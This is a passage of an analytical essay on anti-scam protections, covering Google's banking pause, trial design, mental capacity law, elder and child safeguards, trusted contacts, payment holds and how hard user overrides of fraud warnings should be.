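Google says the British pilot of its banking pause got thousands of people to hang up on potentially costly calls. The pause interrupts people in a situation that fraudsters exploit, so it has probably prevented some losses. But Google's claim doesn't show whether the benefit was large or almost zero.

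Suppose 5,000 people hung up. If 4,000 were talking to fraudsters, and half of those would have paid, the pause saved 2,000 people from fraud. If 4,900 were talking to relatives or genuine support staff, and most of the other 100 were about to hang up anyway, it saved a few dozen. The pause does not depend on what the caller says, so the phone cannot distinguish fraudulent calls from genuine ones. Google does not explain how it knows which calls could have cost money.

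Outsiders would need to know how many people saw the warning, how many of their calls were genuine, and how many similar customers without the pause ended their calls to judge the pilot. They would also need data on later losses, since a fraudster can ring back and move the victim to a laptop. National figures can't show whether the pilot worked, because British losses to authorised push payment fraud rose in 2025, the year it began, but might have risen by more without it.

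In the same announcement, Google cites a YouGov survey it commissioned in the United States, Brazil and India. Android users were 58% more likely than iPhone users to say they had received no scam texts in the previous week. The survey relies on memory and compares people who chose different phones. It also concerns texts, so it provides no evidence about a pause during calls.

### A trial that would measure the effect

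*ShieldUp!* (2025) describes a randomised trial of a scam-training game with 3,000 people in India. One comparison group watched awareness videos and read safety tips, and another played an unrelated game. The researchers tested everyone on both scams and innocent messages, then again 21 days later. A trial of the pause could also use random groups, innocent cases and a follow-up, but it should count losses instead of test answers.

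Google and the banks could introduce the pause for randomly chosen customers first and for the rest some months later. Phones in the waiting group would silently record when the pause would have started, so that researchers could compare people in the same situation. The banks would then count who lost money to fraud, by any route, over the next 90 days. They should also ring a sample of customers in both groups, because *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* found that victims very rarely make formal reports. For genuine calls, they would count the payments that customers delayed or gave up. Comparing how the same people respond to repeated warnings would show whether the effect fades.

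The number of people needed depends on how rare the losses are. If *p*₁ is the share of customers who lose money without the pause and *p*₂ the share with it, each group needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance. If the pause cut losses from 2% of customers to 1.5%, each group would need about 10,800 people. If it cut them from 0.2% to 0.15%, each would need about 110,000. These rates are invented, but a scheme that covers most major British banks might reach such numbers. The main outcome should be the number of victims, because a few huge losses could distort the total in pounds.

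Withholding a protection from people who may be facing a fraudster is uncomfortable, even for a few months. The banks could avoid this by warning everyone and adding the thirty-second wait for only half. That version would measure what is added by the wait, which is the part that overrides the user's wish to continue, but not the benefit of the warning itself.

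## Who decides for children, older adults and people under pressure

Even a well-tested warning will fail some people, so a designer may want to give "vulnerable users" stronger protection than everyone else. That phrase covers people in very different situations. A man with dementia may be unable to follow an explanation of a scam. A twelve-year-old can follow it but has little experience of how adults lie. A healthy woman who has just heard that a thief is emptying her account is frightened, but will probably think clearly again in an hour or two.

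Extra protection can rest on three separate grounds: lack of legal capacity, immaturity, and a passing state such as fear or infatuation. Someone who lacks capacity may need another person to decide for her, perhaps permanently. A child needs limits that loosen as she grows up, while a frightened adult mainly needs time. Old age establishes none of these grounds, because a 75-year-old is not immature, usually has full legal capacity, and may be calm.

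### Capacity and unwise decisions

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires everyone to presume that an adult has capacity until somebody shows otherwise. A person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain makes her unable to understand, retain or weigh the information relevant to the decision in question, or to communicate her decision. Others must first take all practicable steps to help her decide, such as explaining things in simple language. They may not infer a lack of capacity merely from her age or an unwise decision.

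According to the official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the test for mental capacity concerns one decision at one time. Someone may be able to choose her friends but not manage her investments, or may have capacity in the morning and lose it by the evening.

A woman who pays a fraudster because she believes a false story about her bank account usually passes the legal test of mental capacity, since she can understand and weigh information. Under Feinberg's test of voluntariness, however, her payment is not voluntary, because she was deceived. A soft paternalist may therefore want to interrupt people who have legal capacity. But a designer cannot use the law's protection of people with dementia to justify blocking everyone over 70.

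The inquest into the death of Janet Fordham, a retired housekeeper from Devon, shows how much capacity law lets people decide for themselves. Henrys reports in *Widow died in Ghana crash after losing up to £1 million* that she lost between £800,000 and £1 million in romance frauds from 2017 to 2022. Her banks and the post office stopped her transfers, so she withdrew £500 a day in cash. She sold her home and lived in a caravan in her son's garden. In October 2022 she flew to Ghana to meet a man who had offered to recover her money, and she died there in a road accident in February 2023, aged 69. Her family had consulted her doctor and taken legal advice, but they could not stop her because she had capacity.

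A police officer told the inquest that Mrs Fordham made these decisions of her own free will. A soft paternalist could reply that she was deceived about who the men were. But her daughter-in-law said that nobody would ever know whether Mrs Fordham believed the men or kept paying because she couldn't accept that the money was gone. If her family couldn't tell which it was, a model on her phone would have had little chance of telling.

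A court reached a different result for BU, a 70-year-old woman with vascular dementia. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Coercive control, capacity and the resolution of an ethical dilemma* describes her attachment to a man nearly twenty years younger with a long record of fraud and theft. In 2021 the judge found that dementia had weakened BU's ability to weigh information and that the man's control had deprived her of independent choice. His influence persisted even though they had been apart for much of the previous year. The court banned him from contacting her but left the order open to review, hoping that therapy would help her decide for herself. The judge appears to have accepted that BU had capacity to marry, and had to use a separate order to bar her from marrying him.

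BU and Mrs Fordham were both attached to men their families distrusted, but BU's diagnosis gave the court a power over her that nobody had over Mrs Fordham. Without this distinction, relatives could ask a court to overrule anyone whose choice of partner seemed foolish, although distinguishing people by diagnosis can look arbitrary.

English judges can also protect adults who have capacity, using the High Court's "inherent jurisdiction". *The great safety net*, by Brindle, Jawaid and Kennedy, describes this power as a last resort that judges have often used in cases of abuse, coercion or undue influence. Kitzinger and Martin (2025) discuss a mother who had capacity to decide whom she saw, but the judge had her contact with her daughter supervised because the daughter exercised undue influence over her. Landmark Chambers' *Decision making, mental capacity and undue influence* argues that the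 courts have been wrong to intervene in vulnerable people's unwise decisions when nobody has proved a legal wrong. Fraud is a legal wrong, so this criticism applies less to protecting a scam victim if someone can prove the scam.

### What relatives report about elder scams

Many families face the problem long before a court does. Wang, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *I Don't Think It's a Scam*, collected posts about scams targeting older adults, 13,082 from Reddit and 3,933 from Baidu Tieba, a Chinese forum. In one post, a grandfather dismissed a police warning because of what he knew about his bank's alerts.

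Only 3,979 of the Reddit posts recorded how the older person reacted to the suspicion of a scam. In 68.0% of these, the person resisted or stayed involved. The share depended heavily on the scam:

| Type of scam on Reddit | Posts recording resistance or continued involvement |
| --- | --- |
| Romance | 90.7% |
| Investment | 86.3% |
| Impersonation of an organisation or authority | 31.5% |
| Phishing or account takeover | 28.2% |

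The pattern fits the difference between fear and attachment. A victim's fear of a fake police officer may fade once the call ends, but an online lover has had months to become part of the victim's life. One woman told her adult child that, whatever else might be true, her online contact talked kindly to her, and that she wanted to find out on her own. She may have understood the warning and decided that the companionship was worth the risk.

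Relatives' actions also varied with the older person's reaction. They locked accounts or changed passwords in 33.3% of posts where the person accepted the warning, but in only 8.9% where the person resisted. They monitored the person's phone or internet use more often after resistance (17.4%) than after acceptance (6.9%), and also took over the person's finances more often (7.2% compared with 4.0%). This is probably because changing a password is easier when the owner cooperates, while a worried relative can sometimes monitor a phone secretly. If so, the people who object most are the most likely to face the most intrusive measures.

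These figures don't measure how often older people reject warnings. The posts probably overrepresent rejected warnings, because a daughter whose father hangs up on a scammer when she tells him to has little reason to ask strangers for advice. The figures also include no comparison with younger victims, so they provide no evidence that older people are more stubborn. Relatives spotted the scam in 74.4% of the Reddit posts, but that share may partly reflect who was posting, since relatives presumably wrote many of them.

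A language model labelled the posts, and an early check found that its labels for reactions and family measures agreed poorly with human ones. Wang and colleagues then had two people relabel 1,000 posts. In that sample, relatives locked accounts in 21.6% of posts with acceptance and 7.8% of those with resistance. Locking was still more common with acceptance, but the gap shrank from about 24 percentage points to 14. The posts also don't establish cause. Acceptance may make it possible to lock an account, or families who get on well may find both easier.

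The posts are good evidence that thousands of families know about a scam but cannot stop it, and that romance and investment fraud are the hardest to stop. Wang and colleagues used different categories for posts on Baidu Tieba, where 41.9% of the 1,057 posts about confronting an older person described someone who still believed in the scam.

### What older adults say they want

For *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (2025), LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues held focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 at an American independent living facility. They discussed callers who use AI to imitate a relative's voice. Many participants had already agreed on a secret word with their families or checked suspicious stories by calling a relative themselves. One woman caught an impostor by asking which of her three grandsons he was.

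Some followed relatives' advice to let unknown calls go to voicemail and missed urgent medical notices as a result. Others were anxious about the technology itself, and one feared she would eventually press the wrong button. A phone that interrupts her with unfamiliar choices might make that fear worse.

In the methods the 37 older participants described, a relative gives advice or confirms a fact, and the older person still decides. This is some evidence in favor of help that people arrange beforehand and control themselves. But the participants all lived in one facility, and the researchers were specifically interested in help from younger relatives. People who have no family, or who distrust theirs, might prefer help from a bank employee or a machine.

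*Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that older adults want more information about new scams, but that some refuse help from their families or hide things from them. These wishes are compatible, because a person can want to know how a scam works without wanting her son to read her messages.

Deng and colleagues tested a way to teach that knowledge to 144 older adults in China. Some chatted with a simulated scammer, some advised a simulated victim, some watched a scam unfold, and the rest only read about fraud. Those who chatted with the scammer or advised the victim became better at spotting signs of fraud than those who only read, but the difference had disappeared by a later test. Training respects people's independence, but this kind may need repeating.

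LaRubbio and colleagues write that older adults are not inherently more vulnerable to scams than others, but Deng and colleagues list age-related risks such as cognitive decline. Even if the average risk rises with age, no one can tell from a birth date whether a particular customer needs help. Her age may be a reason to offer her scam protection prominently, but not to impose it.

### Nude images on children's phones

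Age matters for children because nobody can test every child's judgement before each decision. The law sets different age limits for different purposes. Most powers under the Mental Capacity Act apply only to people aged 16 or over, but a person must be at least 18 to appoint an attorney under it.

The Apple and Google tools that blur nude images run on the device and treat users differently by age. According to Apple, its Communication Safety feature covers Messages, FaceTime, shared albums and some other apps, and since iOS 27 it also looks for gore and violence. Google's sensitive content warnings work in Google Messages.

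| User | Apple | Google Messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 13 | On by default; blurs the image, and viewing it needs a parent's passcode if the parent has set one | On by default for supervised children; blurs the image, but the child can view or send it after a warning |
| 13 to 17 | On by default; the teenager can view or send the image after warnings | On by default; the teenager can view or send the image after a warning, and can switch the feature off if no parent supervises the account |
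| Adult | Optional | Off by default |

Apple's defaults apply only to child accounts in a family group, so they don't cover a child who uses an adult's account. Google says its detector sometimes flags innocent pictures and misses nude ones.

Neither company describes an automatic alert to parents. The alerts Apple planned and dropped would have been optional, and MacRumors (2021) reported that they would never have covered teenagers. Without them, as MacRumors noted, the choice lay entirely with the child. The later passcode rule gives parents of younger children a say again, but a parent learns about the picture only if the child asks to see it, whereas an alert would have gone out regardless of the child's wishes. TidBITS's *Communication Safety Requires a Screen Time Password in Latest Systems* (2024) judged the rule reasonable because it adds a check for young children without making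 things harder for older teenagers.

Parents have a serious argument for knowing more about their children's calls and messages. A fourteen-year-old being groomed by an adult may be too infatuated, frightened or ashamed to ever mention it, and a parent who knew could contact the police. But teenagers need some privacy to learn to manage relationships, and one who expects a parent to hear about every mistake may move to an app without protection.

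Alerting a parent is most dangerous when that parent might harm the child. In 2021 more than 90 civil society groups warned Apple that an abusive adult might run the family account, and that alerts put gay and transgender children with unsympathetic parents at particular risk. An alert about a nude picture could reveal a boy's relationship with another boy to a father who would throw him out of the house. Apple's current design offers to help a child message a trusted adult, who need not be a parent if the child is 13 or older. That seems the better default, because a phone cannot detect whether a parent is violent.

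According to Google's *Sensitive content warnings for supervised users*, a child's phone notifies the child when a parent turns the warnings on or off. This is a small but useful protection because the parent cannot change the setting secretly.

Britain wants to move from interrupting to blocking. In September 2026, *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026) announced a law that would make it impossible for anyone under 18 to take, view or send nude images on a device. The block would be on by default and cover the camera and other companies' apps, and adults would have to prove their age to lift it. *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that ministers decided the companies' voluntary offers fell short but gave no date for the law.

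The case for a block rests on crimes such as sextortion, in which somebody obtains a nude picture and threatens to publish it. A British charity's service for removing such pictures received 19 sextortion reports in 2022 and 394 in 2025. A child under threat may dismiss any warning, and nobody can reliably recall a picture once it has been sent. These are good reasons to intervene more forcefully with a child than with an adult who might lose money that a bank can refund.

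However, the block would apply the same restrictions to a 17-year-old as to a 7-year-old. In Britain people can consent to sex at 16, although sexual images of anyone under 18 are illegal. A false alarm could also stop a teenager from photographing a rash for a doctor. Because every phone would start in the restricted state, adults would have to identify themselves to use their cameras freely. Privacy experts object to the scanning itself, according to Stanciuc. But a block can work without notifying anyone. For a teenager with a hostile parent, silently stopping a picture may be much safer than letting it through and alerting the family.

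### Trusted contacts, holds and relatives who monitor

American brokers use a compromise between leaving an adult client alone and letting someone else take over. FINRA, which oversees them, requires brokers to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact for each individual client, though the client may decline to give one. The broker can ask the contact about the client's health or tell the contact about suspected exploitation, but the role does not give the contact the right to trade or withdraw money.

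A second FINRA rule, in the version that took effect in 2022, lets a brokerage firm hold a payment or trade if it reasonably believes somebody is financially exploiting the client. The first hold lasts up to 15 business days, during which the firm must review the facts. The firm can add 10 business days if the review supports its suspicion, and another 30 if it has also reported the matter to a state authority or a court. The maximum is 55 business days, or about eleven weeks. Within two business days, the firm must tell the account holders and the trusted contact, except anyone it suspects of the exploitation.

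The rule on holding suspicious transactions covers clients aged 65 and over, plus younger adults whose impairment leaves them unable to protect themselves. It does not cover a healthy 64-year-old deceived by a fake fiancé, though the suspicion of fraud justifies a delay at any age. British banks can delay suspicious payments regardless of the customer's age, and Singapore's restriction orders do not require a lack of capacity.

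Relatives often arrange something less formal, such as software that copies warnings to a daughter's phone. This could help a mother who wants a second opinion but forgets to ask for one. But the daughter may also learn whom her mother talks to and what about, which is much more than a trusted contact normally learns. An alert reading only "please ring your mother" would keep most of the benefit without revealing the conversation.

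A lasting power of attorney gives someone else the most control. The attorney can manage the person's property and, if the document allows it, may start while the person still has capacity. Under the Mental Capacity Act, the person can revoke the power whenever she has capacity to do so. A scammer can exploit that freedom. In one post that Wang and colleagues studied, a relative who had taken control of a victim's accounts found that the scammer was coaching the victim on how to regain it.

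### When the helper is the abuser

All these arrangements rely on the helper being honest. About 12% of the Reddit posts that Wang and colleagues studied (1,530) concerned exploitation by carers or relatives. The abuser isolated the victim in 21% of these posts, a larger share than for any other type of scam in the study. An arrangement that gives the nearest relative more power could make such cases worse.

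| Arrangement | How an abusive partner or relative could misuse it |
| --- | --- |
| Trusted contact | Learn from the broker that she is moving money, or tell the broker that she is confused |
| Temporary hold | Report her new partner or her lawyer as a fraudster, and delay the money she needs |
| Copied alerts or call monitoring | Discover that she has rung a refuge, or question her about every unknown number |
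| Lasting power of attorney | Take her money while claiming to protect it |
| Parental controls | Use the passcode to inspect a teenager's private relationships |

A scam detector may wrongly flag calls to a woman who is planning to leave a violent husband. A stranger from a support organisation rings from an unknown number, advises her to tell nobody at home, and suggests that she move some money into a new account, all of which are also signs of a "safe account" scam. A warning shown only to her takes a few seconds of her time, but one copied to her husband as her chosen contact may put her life at risk.

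Wang and colleagues suggest a better division of power, in which relatives can report suspected fraud to the bank, but the bank checks the report and the customer keeps control of the account. An abuser could still make a false report, so staff should speak to the customer alone before they act. She should also be able to change her trusted contact without the bank telling the old one. Even then, a malicious report might delay her leaving the abuser by days, which is a good reason to keep holds short until someone has checked the facts.

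Courts can restrain a helper, but slowly. Mondaq's *Undue influence and restrictions imposed on existing lasting powers of attorney* describes what appears to be the same mother and daughter as in Kitzinger and Martin's account. The judge left the daughter's power of attorney over her mother's health and welfare in force but imposed eleven conditions on how she could use it. No judge sets such conditions when a phone setting names a relative as protector.

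### Agreeing in advance to be stopped

A person can avoid relying on relatives by choosing her own restrictions while she is calm. For example, she could tell her bank to hold any payment above £5,000 to a new recipient until the next day, even if she later insists it is urgent. Philosophers call this a Ulysses contract, after the Greek hero who wanted to hear the Sirens' song and had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore any order to release him.

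English law makes some of a person's earlier choices binding, but mainly after she loses mental capacity. Doctors must then follow a valid advance decision to refuse medical treatment, and anyone deciding in her best interests must consider what she wrote earlier. While she has capacity, she can withdraw the advance decision or revoke a power of attorney. A scam victim normally keeps her capacity, so if her instruction to a protective AI followed the same rules, she could cancel it when a fraudster told her to.

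Gambling self-exclusion is a closer model. Through GAMSTOP, people in Britain can exclude themselves from licensed gambling websites for at least six months, and they cannot cancel early. But gambling sites are easy to identify, whereas an instruction to stop "scams" would depend on a detector's estimate, so the woman would also be binding herself to its mistakes. Her January instruction avoids this because the bank can check the amount and the recipient without judging what anybody said.

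Scholars have long disputed whether the earlier choice should prevail in cases of dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that respecting people's autonomy can require following the wishes they formed while competent, even if they now seem to want something else. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser objected that this may sacrifice the interests of the person who exists now to values she no longer has. A scam victim's present wishes are harder to dismiss because she is competent, but she may be deceived, which weakens the claim that her present choice expresses what she wants.

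Suppose the woman tries to send £6,000 because she believes the false bank employee. She still wants to keep her savings safe, as she did in January, so holding the payment serves that aim. If she instead suspects that her online friend is a fraud but wants to help him anyway, her priorities have changed, and it is hard to see why those she had in January should outrank her current ones. If the recipient is an honest builder, the instruction has held up a payment she did not foresee.

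The bank may not know which case it faces, so the length of the restriction matters a lot. A day's delay gives the deceived woman time to ring the bank and is only a small inconvenience to the other two. They also have less reason to complain than they would if a company had imposed the delay, because they chose it. A year-long ban would hold a person to the January decision even though their life may have changed completely.

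Advance instructions are therefore better suited to scams that rely on fear than to those that rely on infatuation. Someone frightened by a caller posing as a police officer may see through the lie after a night's sleep, but Mrs Fordham kept paying for five years. Someone who worries about being drawn into a romance scam could instead instruct the bank to hold large payments until she has discussed them with a named friend. The friend could not veto a payment, so the decision would still be hers.

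An advance instruction is reliable only if the person made it freely. Open Justice Court of Protection's *Authenticity of a “Living Will”* describes a 2025 dispute in which a man's family claimed that his written refusal of treatment was forged or made under duress. While the court considered the claim, doctors kept giving him treatment that he may have validly refused. A controlling husband could similarly sit beside his wife while she named him as the person to consult about every large payment. A bank that accepts such instructions should therefore take them from the customer in private and ask her each year whether she still wants them.

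## How a user should be able to overrule the system

A user needs to be able to overrule the system because the software or the bank will sometimes be wrong, but a scammer can talk her through any override she can operate. Even an instruction she gave her bank in advance protects her only until somebody persuades her to cancel it. Suppose she is on the phone with a man who really does work for her bank, her savings account matures today, and a pause is holding up a transfer she has to make by five o'clock. Removing the pause with one tap would let her meet the deadline, but a fraudster would tell her to make the same tap.

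Scammers already coach victims to get past their bank's safeguards. Which?'s *The psychology of scams* draws on interviews with 20 victims of bank transfer scams, whose scammers often coached them to ignore their bank's warnings. ANZ's *Would I lie to you?* (2026), a press release from the Australian bank, describes customers who walk into branches with headphones in, or a phone in a pocket, while someone tells them what to say. A scammer who can direct a conversation with a bank clerk could also tell a victim to press an override button.

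An override can hinder a fraudster more than an honest user. Requiring a phone restart, for example, delays an honest user by two minutes but ends a fraudster's call. The best designs use steps like this.

### What a coached victim can do with today's controls

| Control | Effort | How long it lasts | What a scammer could have the victim do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Not a scam" button in Google's Scam Detection | One tap | It dismisses the alert; Google doesn't say whether another can follow in the same call | Tap it because "our security check sets that off" |
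| Scam Detection's switch for a single call | Two taps in the call menu | The rest of that call | Turn detection off before he mentions money |
| Trusting a chat in Meta's Scam Alert | Marking the chat after a warning | Permanently, for that chat | Silence every later warning at the first one |
| Google's pause in banking apps | A 30-second wait | Google doesn't say | Wait while he keeps talking, or stop sharing the screen |
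| Google's in-call blocks on risky settings | No override during the call | Until the call ends | Hang up, change the setting and wait for him to ring back |
| Google's verified financial calls | No override; the phone has already hung up | That call | Answer when he rings again from a number with no link to the bank |

WhatsApp makes it too easy to trust a chat permanently. The first warning may come while a stranger is still making small talk, weeks before he asks for money. A user who trusts the chat at that point is judging messages the stranger has not yet written. Scam Detection's single-call switch is better because it resets after the call.

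The block on risky settings is stronger than the table suggests. Android Authority notes that a scammer can get around it by having the victim hang up, install the scammer's app and call back, but that the extra step may make the victim suspicious. The phone also displays a warning that scammers often make this request during calls.

Saving a number as a contact also overrides the system, though it isn't labelled as an override. Scam Detection, Scam Alert and the banking pause all skip the user's contacts, so a fraudster could avoid these checks by saying, "Save my number, then you'll know it's me when I ring tomorrow." Phone makers could prevent much of this by treating a new contact as a stranger for the first few weeks.

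### How long a delay should be

Dutch banks have agreed that a customer who raises her daily transfer limit must wait four hours before the new limit applies. According to ABN AMRO's *Limits for making payments and withdrawing cash*, experience has shown that four hours is long enough for customers to check whether someone is scamming them. DutchNews.nl's *Online bank Bunq steps up security after scam claims* (2024) reports that Bunq, another Dutch bank, holds suspicious payments for 24 hours, during which the customer can cancel. Either a login on a new device or a first payment to a new recipient can trigger the hold.

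The right length for the delay depends on what is keeping the victim from thinking clearly. A thirty-second delay will end before the phone call does. Four hours outlasts most calls and gives her time to ring the bank, and a day also gives her a night's sleep and probably a conversation with someone at home. None of these delays outlasts the coaching ANZ describes, in which offenders build trust over days or weeks. A victim who expects the delay and has a story ready for it will wait it out.

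How long a payment should be held also depends on the sum. Suppose one held payment in 20 is fraudulent, and 40% of victims discover the fraud within four hours and 55% within a day. (These figures are invented.) Holding a £10,000 payment for a day instead of four hours then saves an average of £75 per held payment (0.05 × 0.15 × £10,000). Nineteen of every 20 held payments are honest, so the longer hold is worthwhile if it costs each honest customer less than about £79. For a £200 payment, the limit is about £1.60, and a full day would be hard to defend.

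There is little evidence on how well these waits work. ABN AMRO gives no figures for its claim about four hours. DutchNews.nl (2026) reports that the number of people who fell for fake bank callers with a "safe account" story dropped by 14% in a year, to just under 5,900. The banks credit lower daily transfer limits and new ways to check whether a call is genuine. But total losses to this fraud rose, so the average loss per victim must have risen by more than 16%. Fraudsters may have turned to richer people, or the remaining victims may be the ones a caller can coach through any obstacle. The figures don't separate customers who had to wait from those who didn't, so they can't show what effect the waits had.

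### A day's wait to install an app

Android began using a much more demanding override in August 2026. Google is starting to require app developers to verify their identity, and apps from those who don't will no longer be installable in the normal way on certified Android phones. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* that the rules took effect on September 30 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *Android developer verification will reach every install source* that they will go worldwide from January 2027 and that unregistered apps account for under 1% of installations.

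Google's *Android developer verification* warns of a scam, common in Southeast Asia, that is close to the one the woman may be facing. A caller says that the victim's bank account is compromised, tells her to install a "verification app", and coaches her to ignore the security warnings. The app then captures the codes that protect her account, and the caller empties it.

Google still wanted experienced users to be able to install what they like. Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, sets out the steps for them:

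1. Turn on developer mode in the phone's settings, which nobody does by accident.
2. Confirm that no one is coaching them to do this.
3. Restart the phone and unlock it again, which cuts off any call or remote access.
4. Wait a day, then confirm with a fingerprint, face or PIN.
5. Allow unverified apps for seven days or indefinitely. The phone still shows a warning before each installation, with an "Install anyway" button.

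These steps differ a lot in how much they hinder a fraudster. A coached victim will answer the question about coaching as he tells her to. The fingerprint check confirms that the owner is holding the phone, which stops a thief but doesn't protect an owner who has been deceived. The restart is a small inconvenience for honest users and interrupts the fraudster's call, though he can ring back. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the wait, which is also the step that honest users have most reason to resent. *Users are now getting Android's convoluted sideloading process, and everyone hates it* (Simons, 2026) reports complaints on Reddit and widespread opposition in an earlier reader poll. Developers can avoid the wait by using ADB, a tool for controlling a phone from a computer, which is exempt according to Android Authority's *Google begins rolling out Android's controversial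 new sideloading flow* (2026).

The indefinite option is the weak point because someone who chooses it this year for a hobby app will have no waiting period when a fraudster calls in 2028. Android Authority reports that the setting can even carry over to a new phone. The seven-day option avoids this, but the user has to wait again next time.

Forsythe announced the process months before its release, so his post contains no results. Google could learn something by counting the people who start the process and give up during the wait, although some will be hobbyists who lost interest.

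### Letting the check end the delay

A fixed wait delays even customers who have already checked the caller's story, so it would be better to let the check end the wait. When a caller who says he is from the bank asks a customer to transfer money, the banking app could hold the transfer and show a button that ends the call and rings the bank on a number stored in the app. If the caller is genuine, staff can confirm it and release the money after perhaps a quarter of an hour. If he is a fraudster, the customer can skip the wait only by speaking to the bank's real staff.

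This requires the bank to answer its phone promptly. Staff would also have to expect that some customers have rehearsed a false story, so they should begin by telling the customer whether the bank called her. The fraudster may have made up her entire explanation of the payment, but no coaching can change whether the bank called.

The text on the screen can help if she can compare it with what she has just heard. Rabobank's *Check and change your daily limit* explains the Dutch four-hour wait by describing the scam, in which callers posing as the bank say that the customer's money is not safe and ask the customer to raise the limit and move the money. The bank adds that it never asks customers to do either. If her caller has just asked for both, she can see the problem without having to trust a detector. But a bank's claim that it never does something has to be true, and her own bank couldn't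 use this one if its staff really do ring customers about maturing accounts.

A user can also end a delay by getting a second person's agreement. Monzo's *Trusted Contacts* describes the British bank's optional check, in which up to three people chosen by the customer can say whether a payment looks safe. If a contact calls the payment "suspicious", the customer can still make it by passing a different check. Monzo's *Added Security* lists the alternatives as being in a known location, such as her home, or scanning a secret code that she keeps elsewhere. Customers must set up at least two checks, and anyone who can't use any of them can record a video to prove who they are.

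Nobody gets locked out of their money under this scheme. But the alternatives to asking a friend check where the customer is or who she is, which helps against a thief with her phone but not against a scammer, because a deceived customer at home can easily pass. Monzo could make the friend's answer binding, but that would give the friend a veto over her money, with the risks of abuse that come with any trusted contact. As a compromise, the friend's doubt could lengthen the delay, say from four hours to a day, and leave the decision with the customer.

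### Overrides that expire and settings that loosen slowly

An override should end when the reason for it ends. ABN AMRO's *Changing your debit card limit* explains that customers who set a daily transfer limit above €2,500 must give an end date, after which the old limit returns. Someone who raises the limit to buy a car therefore doesn't leave her savings exposed for years. WhatsApp could similarly end a chat's trusted status after a month, or when the stranger first asks for money.

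It also makes sense to let users tighten a protection immediately but loosen it only after a delay, because loosening it by mistake can cost a person her savings, whereas the usual harm from tightening it by mistake is some lost time. The EU's new payment rules take this approach. Under the April 2026 text from the Council of the EU (2026), a customer who raises her spending limit remotely has to wait four hours. She may shorten the delay or opt out of it, but that change is subject to the same delay, so a fraudster gains nothing by having her opt out first. A committee of the European Parliament approved the rules in May, according to MLex's *Revised EU payment services rules formally approved by lawmakers* (2026).

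The Dutch banking association, NVB (2025), argued against any right to opt out, because a customer who opts out once has no protection in later transactions. It also wanted banks to be able to switch the delay on for vulnerable customers, who often don't use such tools. The concern about later transactions is a good one, but an opt-out that expired after a year would largely address it while still leaving customers the choice.

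An abuser could exploit this asymmetry. A husband with access to his wife's banking app could lower her limit in seconds on the evening she plans to leave, and she would have to wait four hours to undo it. Bank staff should be able to restore the old limit sooner after speaking to her alone.

### Logs, corrections and appeals

Users discover some mistakes only afterwards. WhatsApp's log lists flagged messages and whether a warning appeared, but Meta doesn't mention a reason for each flag. Google's call detector keeps neither audio nor a transcript, so nobody can find the sentence that set it off. This protects the caller's privacy but also removes the evidence that he said nothing wrong. The phone could keep a short entry with the time, the number and the type of scam suspected, but none of the words. A patient might then notice that calls from her clinic set off an alarm every month. She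 should be able to delete the entries, because other people may look through her phone.

A WhatsApp user who marks a flagged chat as trusted can also choose to send Meta the last five messages she received, to help improve the model. Meta separately collects anonymous totals of how often users trust a flagged sender and uses them to measure false alarms. But if a scammer coaches a victim into marking him as trusted, Meta counts a correct warning as a false alarm. If this happened often, Meta might conclude that its model was too sensitive and warn fewer people. Asking users again a few weeks later whether they trust the sender would give a more reliable count.

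Neither Google nor Meta describes a way for the flagged person to object, so he has hardly any redress. He is still better off than people under Singapore's restriction orders, who can appeal only to the head of the police, because a private flag stays on one phone and doesn't freeze any bank accounts. If a son's text from a new number is flagged, he can call his mother from another phone, and she can mark the chat as trusted.

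A hospital clerk who calls 200 patients a week can't ask each of them to overrule the system. The hospital needs a way to appeal against the model rather than a single flag. It could send the phone maker its usual script and proof of its identity, and a person there would test the script and reply by a fixed date. Since Meta publishes its model, a hospital could already test its standard messages on that model before sending them.

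Banks would have firmer duties under the EU text. A bank that blocks a customer's card, for example, would generally have to give her specific reasons and reassess the block within two business days. It would also have to offer free help from a person, at least during business hours. Phone makers could reasonably offer organisations the same terms. Two business days is much too slow for a customer whose account matures at five o'clock, which is another reason to let a call to the bank end a delay.

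### A rule for how hard an override should be

An override should be harder to use when the evidence of fraud is better and when the user's loss would be harder to undo. The EU text applies a similar principle to the bank that receives a suspicious payment. The bank may return the money if it has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud, but it must return it only on "strong, consistent and undisputed evidence". For the woman on the phone, the rule might work like this:

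| Evidence | What she is doing | Override |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model's score | Talking | One tap |
| A model's score | Sending £6,000 to a new recipient | A four-hour wait, which a call to the bank can end |
| The bank's record that it is not calling her | Talking | None during the call, but she can ring the bank at once |
| Fraud reports about the recipient's account | Sending £6,000 | A day's wait and a conversation with bank staff |

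Even a high score from the model is weak evidence of a scam, because most alarms can be false when scams are rare. The harm from a mistaken intervention also matters. A wrongly ended call is easy to put right, but a user who could lose a house because of a mistaken delay would need a person who could lift it that afternoon.

The rule has an uncomfortable result when the evidence of fraud is weak. For example, a woman has been writing to a man abroad for eight months and wants to send him £20,000, most of her savings, for an operation. No detector reads their chat because he is in her contacts, nobody has reported his account, and the bank knows only that this is a large first payment. The rule therefore allows the bank only to delay the payment for a few hours and call her, and she tells the bank that he is her fiancé. She may be more thoroughly deceived than anyone who takes a call from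 a fake bank employee, and she stands to lose more. But the bank would have to let her pay, because making the override hard enough to stop her would also stop people whose real fiancés need urgent operations.
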